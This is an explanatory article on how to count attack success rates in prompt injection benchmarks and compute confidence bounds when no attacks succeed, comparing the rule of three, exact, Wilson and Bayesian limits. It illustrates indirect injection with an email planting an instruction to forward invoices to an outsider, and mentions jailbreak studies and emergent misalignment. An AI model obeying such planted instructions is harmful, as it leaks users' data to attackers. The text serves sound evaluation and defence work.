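# Sample sizes and confidence bounds for claims of low prompt injection success rates

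## What an injection benchmark counts and what an upper bound says

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that a large language model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user or developer. AI agents are especially exposed because they are models with access to tools such as an email account, a browser or a payment system. An agent that follows a planted instruction can move money or leak files. To measure how well an agent resists, developers run a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of attacks, and count how many succeed. When none do, how high the true success rate could still be depends on how many attacks the benchmark contains and how much they differ from one another.

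### From an email to a test case

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a request for the assistant to forward all mail about invoices to an outside address. A robust assistant writes the summary without forwarding anything, while a vulnerable one forwards the mail and may still write a good summary, in which case the user notices nothing. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical blog from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking and attributes it to developers building agents that receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in one combined input. The more general name is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the model will find it instead of communicating with the model directly.

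A test case consists of a user task (summarise the mail), an attacker goal (get the invoices forwarded), a template (a reusable attack wording with a slot for the goal) and a place of injection (the body of an email). *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a framework that other evaluators have since adopted, pairs the user tasks in each simulated workplace with the attacker goals for that workplace. The simulated inboxes, files and web pages contain placeholders for the attack text. Each template is a small function that takes a goal and returns the text to plant, so a single template can serve every goal in the collection.

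Case counts multiply when a benchmark combines templates with goals or contexts. One part of *LivePI* (2026) combines three places of injection with ten templates and five goals, for 150 cases. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep a memory between sessions, combines 24 templates with 12 operational contexts, for 288 cases. Each template's structure and delivery channel stay fixed while the context changes. This is a sensible way to cover many situations, but it also makes large counts easy to reach. A sixth goal would add 30 cases to the 150 in *LivePI* without any new attack wording.

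### What counts as a success

After each run (one execution of a test case), a checker decides whether the attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues use a function that inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the forbidden email was sent. They avoided using a second language model as the judge because an attack good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The checker in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is a true-or-false formula over the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, so a run in which the agent writes a good summary and also forwards the invoices counts as a success on both. When the outcome is free text, a language model answers a yes-or-no question, but it sees only the relevant field, such as the body of one email, and at least two of its three answers must be yes. *LivePI* uses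 a language model as the judge for every case.

The choice of judge changes the count. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. They found similar numbers of full successes, 819 (5.6%) and 772 (5.3%), but when partial compliance was also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%.

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but people mean different things by an attempt. *Render Before Reading* (2026) ran seven templates on each of 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal, 910 trials in all, and defined its rate as the share of pairs on which at least one template succeeded. If ten trials had succeeded, each on a different pair, the rate would be 7.7% per pair and 1.1% per trial. Repeat runs also affect the rate, because language models generate text partly at random and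 the same case can end differently the second time. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

With no successes, the measured rate is 0% whether we count 910 trials or 130 pairs. But the upper confidence bound for a zero result depends almost entirely on the number of observations, so it is higher for 130 pairs than for 910 trials.

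### Why 0% is an observation

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the attack success rate, which an evaluator observes, from the attack success probability, which the evaluator wants to know but can only estimate. The paper is mainly about comparing rates between systems, but the distinction matters just as much for a single system. If none of the 100 attacks in a test succeeded, that result does not support the claim that attacks on the agent succeed 0% of the time, because the claim also covers attacks that nobody ran.

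Take an agent on which attacks truly succeed 1% of the time. It survives any one case with probability 0.99. If the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the result of another once the true rate is known, it survives 100 of them with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is 0.37. More than a third of such tests would end with no successful attack at all. The same calculation for other rates and other numbers of cases gives these chances of a clean result:

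| True success rate | 20 independent cases | 100 independent cases | 600 independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 55% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this calculation for public sets of harmful prompts and calls the result the probability of false certification. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, that probability is 59%. A clean result on 520 independent prompts is strong evidence against a rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. An evaluator can work out before running any prompts which rates a clean result would be strong evidence against.

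### What the upper bound guarantees

When no injections succeed in a test, an upper bound limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be. The usual choice is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. It is one-sided because the true rate can't be below the observed rate of zero, so the only concern is that it is higher.

The evaluator computes the bound using a rule, fixed in advance, that converts a count (so many successes in so many cases) into a number. Whatever the agent's true success rate is, if the evaluator repeated the entire test many times with fresh independent cases, the number would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that Jerzy Neyman, who proposed confidence intervals in the 1930s, repeatedly stressed that the 95% is a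 property of a long sequence of intervals and not of any single one.

A test of 100 independent cases shows how the guarantee works. With no successes, the rule gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which is well approximated by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of cases). With one success, the bound is about 4.7%. If an agent's true rate is 3%, the bound is therefore too low only when the test has no successes. This happens with probability 0.97 to the power of 100, or 4.8%, so the bound is too low in fewer than 5% of repetitions, as the guarantee requires. If the true rate is 1%, the bound is never too low, because 2.95% is the lowest bound the rule can give for 100 cases.

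Among the tests that came out clean, the bound of 2.95% is always wrong for the agent with a 3% rate and always right for the agent with a 1% rate. The most common reading of the bound, "there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.95%", is therefore a mistake, because the bound isn't right in 95% of the clean tests for either agent.

A probability of that kind also requires what Greenland and colleagues call a prior distribution, an assumption about which true rates were plausible before the test. Suppose a laboratory tests many agents on 100 independent cases each, and every agent has a true rate of either 4% or 0.1%. If the two kinds are equally common, about 98% of the agents with no successful injections have a true rate below 2.95%. If 99 in every 100 agents have the 4% rate, that share falls to about 35%. The bound is 2.95% in both situations because its calculation doesn't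 take into account how common each kind of agent is.

The mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such figures. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% rejected all six. Research experience made no meaningful difference. Another study's own answer key listed "95% likelihood" as the most correct interpretation available. Statisticians still argue over milder phrasings, and some would drop the word "confidence" and speak of values "compatible" with the data.

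This wording for a clean result avoids the dispute: "If the true rate were above 2.95%, a test of 100 independent cases would have come out clean less than 5% of the time." It is clumsier than the wrong version, but it needs no prior and states the assumption of independence.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, reports that with one defence in place, the agents took no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios. It gives an upper limit of 1.58% next to the zero and calls the result a "sample-level safety estimate", which is good practice. The 1.58% is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. A one-sided 95% bound on the same count is lower, at about 1.2%, so readers comparing bounds from different papers have to check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

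### A benchmark of 600 cases

In an invented example, a team tests an office assistant on 600 cases. It wrote 20 templates and used each in 30 cases, varying the user task, the attacker goal and the place of injection. It ran every case once, and the checker found no successes, so the attack success rate is 0 out of 600. To calculate an upper bound, the team needs to know how many independent observations it has, and that number is debatable with this design.

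The argument for a sample size of 600 is that the assistant had 600 different opportunities to fail. Thirty cases that share a template can still differ in ways that affect whether an attack succeeds. In 2024 experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-4o faced the same attack template in every simulated workplace. Attacks succeeded in 92% of the cases set in a Slack workspace, but in none of the cases where the attacker's goal was to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details.

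The case for 20 comes from the same experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues also kept the agent and the tasks fixed and changed only the template. Three of the four templates succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 57.7% of the time. If the template matters that much, an assistant that has learned to ignore a particular one may ignore it in all 30 cases for the same reason, so the last 29 results add little to the first.

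The table of clean results shows that an assistant with a true injection success rate of 1% would pass the benchmark with no successful injections about once in 400 runs if the team has 600 independent observations, but four times out of five if it has only 20. The number of independent observations could be anywhere from 20 to 600, and the reported result would be 0 out of 600 in every case.

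## Deciding which success rate the claim is about

The team with 600 clean cases has either 600 observations or 20, depending on what it wants to claim. It might claim only that the office assistant resists the 600 attacks on its list, perhaps because the team reruns that list after every software update. It might claim that the assistant would resist the same 20 templates with other user tasks and attacker goals. Or it might claim that the assistant would resist templates nobody has tried on it, which is probably what a customer understands by "0% attack success rate". These claims are about three different success rates, and the clean result is much weaker evidence for the last than for the first.

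### Three claims from one clean result

To count independent trials, the team has to ask what chance decided in its test and could have decided differently.

| Claim | What is random | One independent trial | Trials in the 600-case test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant resists the listed cases | The model's sampling | A fresh run of a listed case | 600 |
| It resists further cases with the same templates | The sampling and the choice of tasks, goals and places of injection | A newly drawn case | 600, if the team drew each case separately |
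| It resists untried templates | All of the above and the choice of templates | A newly drawn template | 20 |

If the claim is only about the listed cases, it doesn't matter that 30 of them share a template. Those 30 may all be hard to attack for the same reason, but the claim covers exactly these cases, however hard they are. Given each case's own success probability, the runs are independent as long as each starts in a fresh environment and the assistant keeps no memory of earlier ones.

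The cases don't have to be equally vulnerable either. Suppose the success rate averaged over the list is 1%. If every case has a 1% rate, there is a 0.2% chance that no injection succeeds in 600 runs. If six cases always succeed and the other 594 never do, the average is still 1%, but the test is certain to find successes. For a given average, equal rates give the highest chance of seeing no successes, so a bound that assumes equal rates is conservative.

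If the claim is about further cases with the same templates, the number of trials depends on how the team built its list of cases. If it drew a new combination of task, goal and place for every case, it has 600 trials. If it wrote 30 combinations and used each one with all 20 templates, it made only 30 draws, and any type of task missing from those 30 is missing from the whole benchmark.

Repeat runs don't add trials for this claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more widely. It uses the prompt as the unit of inference because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Before this training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, but these were 50 answers to each of eight questions, so the sample size for a claim about other questions is eight.

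For a claim about untried templates, the sample size is 20, the number of templates the team tested. Running 30 cases under each template gives a better estimate for that template but no direct information about others, so the upper bound has to be calculated from 20. Even then, the bound is valid only if the tested templates resemble a random draw from the untried ones. Nobody has a list of all possible attack wordings to draw from, and a real attacker doesn't choose at random.

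### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the claim is about exactly the values in the test, and random if those values represent others the test might have contained. Templates are fixed in the first two claims and random in the third, although all three claims rest on the same data. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a paper on claims about GPT-4's abilities, gives an informal definition in which a factor is fixed if the particular choice doesn't affect how general a claim one can make.

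The paper borrows a thought experiment from psycholinguistics that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark developed in 1973. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs on a language task, each using a different random selection of words. One finds a significantly higher average for nouns, and the other for verbs. Each result can be right about the words tested, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Recruiting more participants would only make both experimenters surer of contradictory conclusions. Clark called the error of generalizing beyond the tested words in this way the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An evaluator commits it by running 20 templates thousands of times and then making a claim about templates in general.

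The clearest case is a deterministic agent, which always does the same thing with the same input. If it resists all 600 listed cases once, it will resist them every time. The success rate on the list is then exactly 0%, with no sampling error and no need for an upper bound, because the team has observed the whole population the claim is about.

The same result still has its full sampling error as an estimate of the success rate for untried templates. Suppose one in ten of the templates that the team might have written would succeed against the deterministic agent. The chance that all 20 templates the team did write would fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. Running the benchmark ten times would give 6,000 failed attacks instead of 600, but the chance of having missed every dangerous template would still be 12%.

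*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks in general. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, compares the two on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

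The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy, but it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between questions as random variation even though the questions are fixed. So an evaluator who doesn't say which accuracy they mean can be too cautious or too confident.

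### Four rates from the same runs

Even after the team has chosen its claim, it can count successes in several ways. Take a scenario to be a user task with its attacker goal and place of injection, so that a scenario combined with a template is one test case. In a small test with four templates and five scenarios, a team runs each of the 20 cases five times, and six of the 100 runs succeed:

| Successes in five runs | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D |
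|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate per run is 6%. Three of the 20 cases had at least one success in their five runs, so the rate per case is 15%. An attacker who could try every template five times would succeed in two of the five scenarios, so the rate per scenario is 40%. Two of the four templates succeeded at least once, so the rate per template is 50%. All four figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "attack success rate" can't tell which one it is.

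Even a more specific name can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of attacker goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. In the small test, the first rate is 40% and the second is template A's 16% (four successes in 25 runs).

Anthropic reports tests of its Claude models in the same range of units. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers 129 web environments with ten tries in each, and gives both the share of all tries that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If that test also allowed ten tries per scenario, the result is both 0 out of 129 scenarios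 and 0 out of 1,290 tries. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attacker gets through within ten tries, and about 0.23% on the share of single tries that succeed. The second bound also assumes that the tries are independent, which they aren't if the attacker learns from each failure.

When some attempts succeed, the same success rate per attempt is compatible with very different rates per scenario. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment against its browser agent and reported the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The smallest sample in the chart is about 2,200 attempts, or 22 environments if the attacker used all its attempts. At that size, 1.4% is about 31 successes, which could all have occurred in one environment or included at least one in every environment.

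Converting one rate into the other with a formula requires a strong assumption. If every target has the same success rate p per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The formula gives 3.0% within 15. For Opus 4.8 it gives 7.2%, but the measured rate was 5.5%. A likely reason for both gaps is that some targets are easier than others, so repeated successes fall on the same ones.

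### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the probabilities the rates estimate would make sense if the evaluator knew them exactly. An evaluator specifies such a probability by stating what counts as a success, which population of attacker goals the claim covers, the conditions of the attacks, and how results combine into a rate (success on one attempt, or at least one success in several).

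Their main example comes from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request. An earlier paper compared two methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 31% rate refined an attack over 500 steps, then sampled one response per harmful request. The other method sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted the request as a success if the judge classed the response with the highest harm score as a successful jailbreak. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that the method with the higher rate is better.

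To see how much the method of counting successes mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of the model's output), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but a larger number went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely.

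The same thing can happen with injections. If every case succeeds in 1% of runs, about 39% of cases will succeed at least once in 50 runs. If one case in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate per run is again 1%, but only 1% of cases will ever succeed.

The second condition, measurement validity, is that each observed rate must be a valid measurement of the probability it stands for. A rate can fail this condition when the test cases don't belong to the population in the claim. For example, ten requests in a published set of 160 "harmful" requests concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate and found one clear violation, seven borderline requests and two that clearly broke no rule.

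Errors by the judge can also distort the measured success rate. If α is the true success probability, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. They differ because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives is different for each system.

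### Four flagged prompts and 1,640 responses

A single result can also mix two units. Kaur analyses an example from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. The example concerns harmful prompts, not injections, but the counting problem is the same. On 328 prompts held out from training, Anthropic reports four cases in which a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses.

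Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, and Kaur gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. This is informative about prompts, but users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, with an upper limit of about 0.6%, but this divides a count of prompts by a count of responses.

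If the card counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. If it used another rule, such as an average over the five, some of the other 324 prompts might also have produced harmful responses, which would make that range wrong. The card notes that in one of the four cases the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses, so at least one prompt produced more than one harmful response. This also suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, so even a full count of harmful responses wouldn't have given 1,640 independent trials for a claim about new prompts.

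## Calculating the bound when the cases are independent

Once an evaluator has settled what counts as one independent trial, the bound for a clean result takes a single line of algebra. If the true success rate is p, a test of n independent cases comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

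(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 100 cases, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%.

### The rule of three

Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that the rule of three comes from taking logarithms. The equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or 3/n after rounding. Both approximations raise the result, so 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound and therefore a cautious estimate.

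Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with a medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In their example, an older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so these results can't show that the new agent is safer.

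In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. The upper bounds for the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

Statisticians have since adjusted the rule for small samples. Jovanovic and Levy (1997) derived 3/(n + 1) from a Bayesian argument. Browne, in the published *Comments and Replies* on a later paper about the rule, found by trial and error that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. (That is 1% of the bound itself, not one percentage point.)

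| Clean independent cases | Exact bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 2.95% |
| 600 | 0.498% | 0.500% | 0.499% |

The choice of formula matters far less than the choice of n. The benchmark's bound is 0.5% if all 600 cases are independent trials for the team's claim, and 13.9% if only the 20 templates are. Refining the rule of three changes the bound by no more than about one percentage point at either size.

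### How many clean cases a limit needs

Before a test, the evaluator can solve the same equation for n. To support a limit of p after a clean result, the test needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent cases, rounded up. A different confidence level replaces 0.05 with 0.10 or 0.01:

| Limit to support | Cases at 90% confidence | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
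| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The shortcut for the limit is 3/n at 95% confidence, 2.3/n at 90%, and 4.6/n at 99%. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the number of cases needed, while lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten.

Kaur reviewed eight public evaluation suites, and seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit. The largest has 2,100, which is too few for a 0.1% limit. If no injection succeeded on any of the 2,100 prompts, the upper bound would be 0.14%, provided that the prompts were independent.

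The evaluator also has to choose the confidence level before seeing the result. A test of 250 cases with no successful injections supports a limit of 1% at 90% confidence (the bound is 0.92%) but not at 95% (1.19%). An evaluator who picks the level afterwards can usually find one at which the desired limit holds.

### When a few attacks succeed

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies a practical weakness of the rule of three, which is that it loses its simplicity as soon as the count isn't zero. The general method is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. If x attacks succeeded, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer successes would have a 5% probability. With one success, the evaluator has to add the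 chance of no successes to the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

With no successes, only the first term remains, which is the equation for a clean test. If there are any successes, p has no simple formula, but standard statistical software can solve for it. For each number of successes, the table gives the number of independent cases needed to bring the limit down to 1%, and the limit in a test of 600 cases.

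| Successful attacks | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Measured rate at that size | Limit with 600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 0.79% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 1.29% |

A team with 600 independent cases could therefore see one attack succeed and still claim a rate below 1%. With two successes it could not, even though its measured rate would be only 0.33%. The quick approximation of 3/n for zero successes becomes about 4.7/n after one success, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

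The sample sizes in the table apply when the evaluator fixes the number of cases in advance. Suppose a team instead plans 299 cases but adds 174 more if exactly one attack succeeds. It claims a rate below 1% if no attack succeeds in the first 299 cases, or if only one succeeds in all 473. If the agent's true rate is exactly 1%, the probability of no successes in the first batch is 5.0%, and the probability of one success there and none in the extension is 2.6%. The team therefore makes the false claim 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the agent has two chances to pass.

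### Five methods applied to 0 out of 100

An evaluator who enters a clean test of 100 cases into statistical software can get an upper limit anywhere from 0% to 3.7%, depending on the method and the settings. Five common methods give these limits:

| Method | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is just above the one-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
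| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 2.95% | 3.62% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 3.70% | 6.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.92% | 3.59% | 5.2% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 2.47% | 14.7% |

The last column shows how often, in the worst case, each one-sided limit would be too low after a clean test. For a limit with a 95% guarantee, this figure can't exceed 5%.

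#### Why the normal approximation collapses

The normal approximation adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate. For a measured rate r from n tests, the standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. When r is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. This happens because the method uses the measured rate in place of the true rate to estimate how much results vary. When the measured rate is zero, the calculation therefore assumes that attacks on the agent never succeed, which is what the evaluator is trying to test.

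The interval is still unreliable when there are a few successes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% interval contains the true rate (its coverage). With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

The sudden drop in coverage comes from tests with exactly one success, for which the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/n. This is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. Exactly one success has a 15% chance at that size, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. Coverage is also low for a benchmark of 600 independent cases, at about 80%.

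Textbooks usually warn against the method when the expected number of successes is small. Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular textbooks and found conditions such as having at least 5 or at least 10 expected successes and failures. They proved that even with at least 5 of each, the lowest coverage can be 87.5% or less however large the sample is. They also argue that conditions based on the observed count don't help, because coverage describes how the method performs over all the counts that could have occurred.

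Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the approximation for language-model benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 80,000 sets of results. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

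The 92.5% overstates how well the method works for injection tests because it is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from the rates found in injection benchmarks. With a true rate of 1% and 100 cases, more than a third of tests are clean, and the normal approximation's interval excludes the true rate in all of them.

#### What Wilson's method assumes

Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, also uses a normal curve, but it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. A rate p stays in the interval if the measured rate is within z standard errors of it, where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With no successes, the upper end is therefore the value of p that equals z times the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Squaring both sides and solving gives z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/103.84, or 3.70%, for 100 cases. (The limit of 1.58%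 that *NetInjectBench* reported for 240 scenarios matches this formula.)

The normal curve still only approximates the distribution of a count, which is strongly lopsided near zero. The error makes the upper end of the two-sided interval slightly too high, but it makes the one-sided limit, with z = 1.645, too low. If an agent's true injection success rate is 2.7%, there is a 6.5% chance that no injection succeeds in 100 independent cases. The one-sided Wilson limit is then 2.63%, which is below the true rate, so the limit is wrong more often than the 5% that a 95% limit allows.

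#### What the Bayesian bounds assume

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior distribution over possible success rates and updates it with the results. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the 95% bound. People wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence bound this way, which is a mistake because that interpretation requires a prior and an ordinary bound doesn't use one.

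Under the uniform prior, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the test. After n clean cases, the probability that the true rate is above p is (1 − p)^(n + 1). Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact bound for n + 1 cases, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one additional clean case. Jovanovic and Levy's 3/(n + 1) comes from this result.

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for an analyst who doesn't want to favour any particular rate. It puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. A clean test makes high rates very unlikely and leaves the extra weight near 0%, so the bound falls to 1.90%. With only 20 clean trials, the bound is 13.3% under the uniform prior and 9.0% under the Jeffreys prior.

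Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this disagreement undermines the idea of a neutral prior for clean results. The choice between such priors makes little practical difference in many problems, but it matters when there are zero successes. Both priors also put half of their probability on rates above 50%, although nobody thought such high rates were that likely for the new contrast agent.

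They prefer a prior that reflects what the analyst already knows. For the contrast agent, they chose one with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Most of that improvement comes from the prior. Jovanovic and Levy's wider family of priors gives an approximate bound of 3/(n + b), where b acts as a number of clean cases assumed before the test. If a developer chooses b = 200 because an earlier version of its agent did well and then runs 100 clean cases, the bound is about 1%, but two thirds of the cases behind it rest on an assumption about how similar the two versions are. That may be reasonable for the developer's own decisions, but readers of a published claim who don't share the assumption need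 the bound from the 100 cases alone.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a high estimate isn't always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. With that figure, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. The researchers instead chose a prior after consulting medical experts and updated it with the 13,000 negatives. The resulting average false-positive rate was about 0.007%, which gave a probability of 5.3%. Overestimating false positives had made a real disorder look less likely. A security team would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound on an injection detector's false-alarm rate to judge whether an alarm was real.

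#### Choosing among the methods

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 trials or fewer and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. Both groups mainly wanted two-sided intervals with coverage close to 95%, and they accept some dips below it.

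Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their simulations from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. A Bayesian interval has the right average coverage whenever its prior matches the distribution of the true rates, so part of the Bayesian method's success was guaranteed. The Bayesian intervals still generally did better than the normal approximation in further simulations with mismatched priors, but good average coverage over many rates does not guarantee good coverage for one agent with a low rate.

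The exception applies to claims that an agent resists injections, since the main danger is a limit that is too low. When no injections succeed, the exact one-sided limit is the lowest that keeps the guarantee. Suppose a method gave a limit of 2.5% for 0 successes out of 100. An agent with a true rate of 2.7% would get that result 6.5% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the 5% allowed. The same argument rules out every limit below the exact one, 2.95%.

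Brown and colleagues similarly found that the upper end of the two-sided Jeffreys interval is too low after zero successes. They proposed replacing it with the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which is the exact two-sided limit.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

After zero successes, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0%, so the interval can miss the true rate only if its upper end is too low. The exact method limits the chance of that to 2.5%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide for users of its statistics software, therefore describes the 95% interval as really giving 97.5% confidence.

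With the exact method, the upper limit is about 3.7/n for a two-sided interval, compared with 3/n for a one-sided bound. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 368 clean cases with the two-sided interval and 299 with the one-sided bound. Two developers with the same evidence, 100 clean cases each, could therefore report different limits, 2.95% using the one-sided bound and 3.62% using the two-sided interval.

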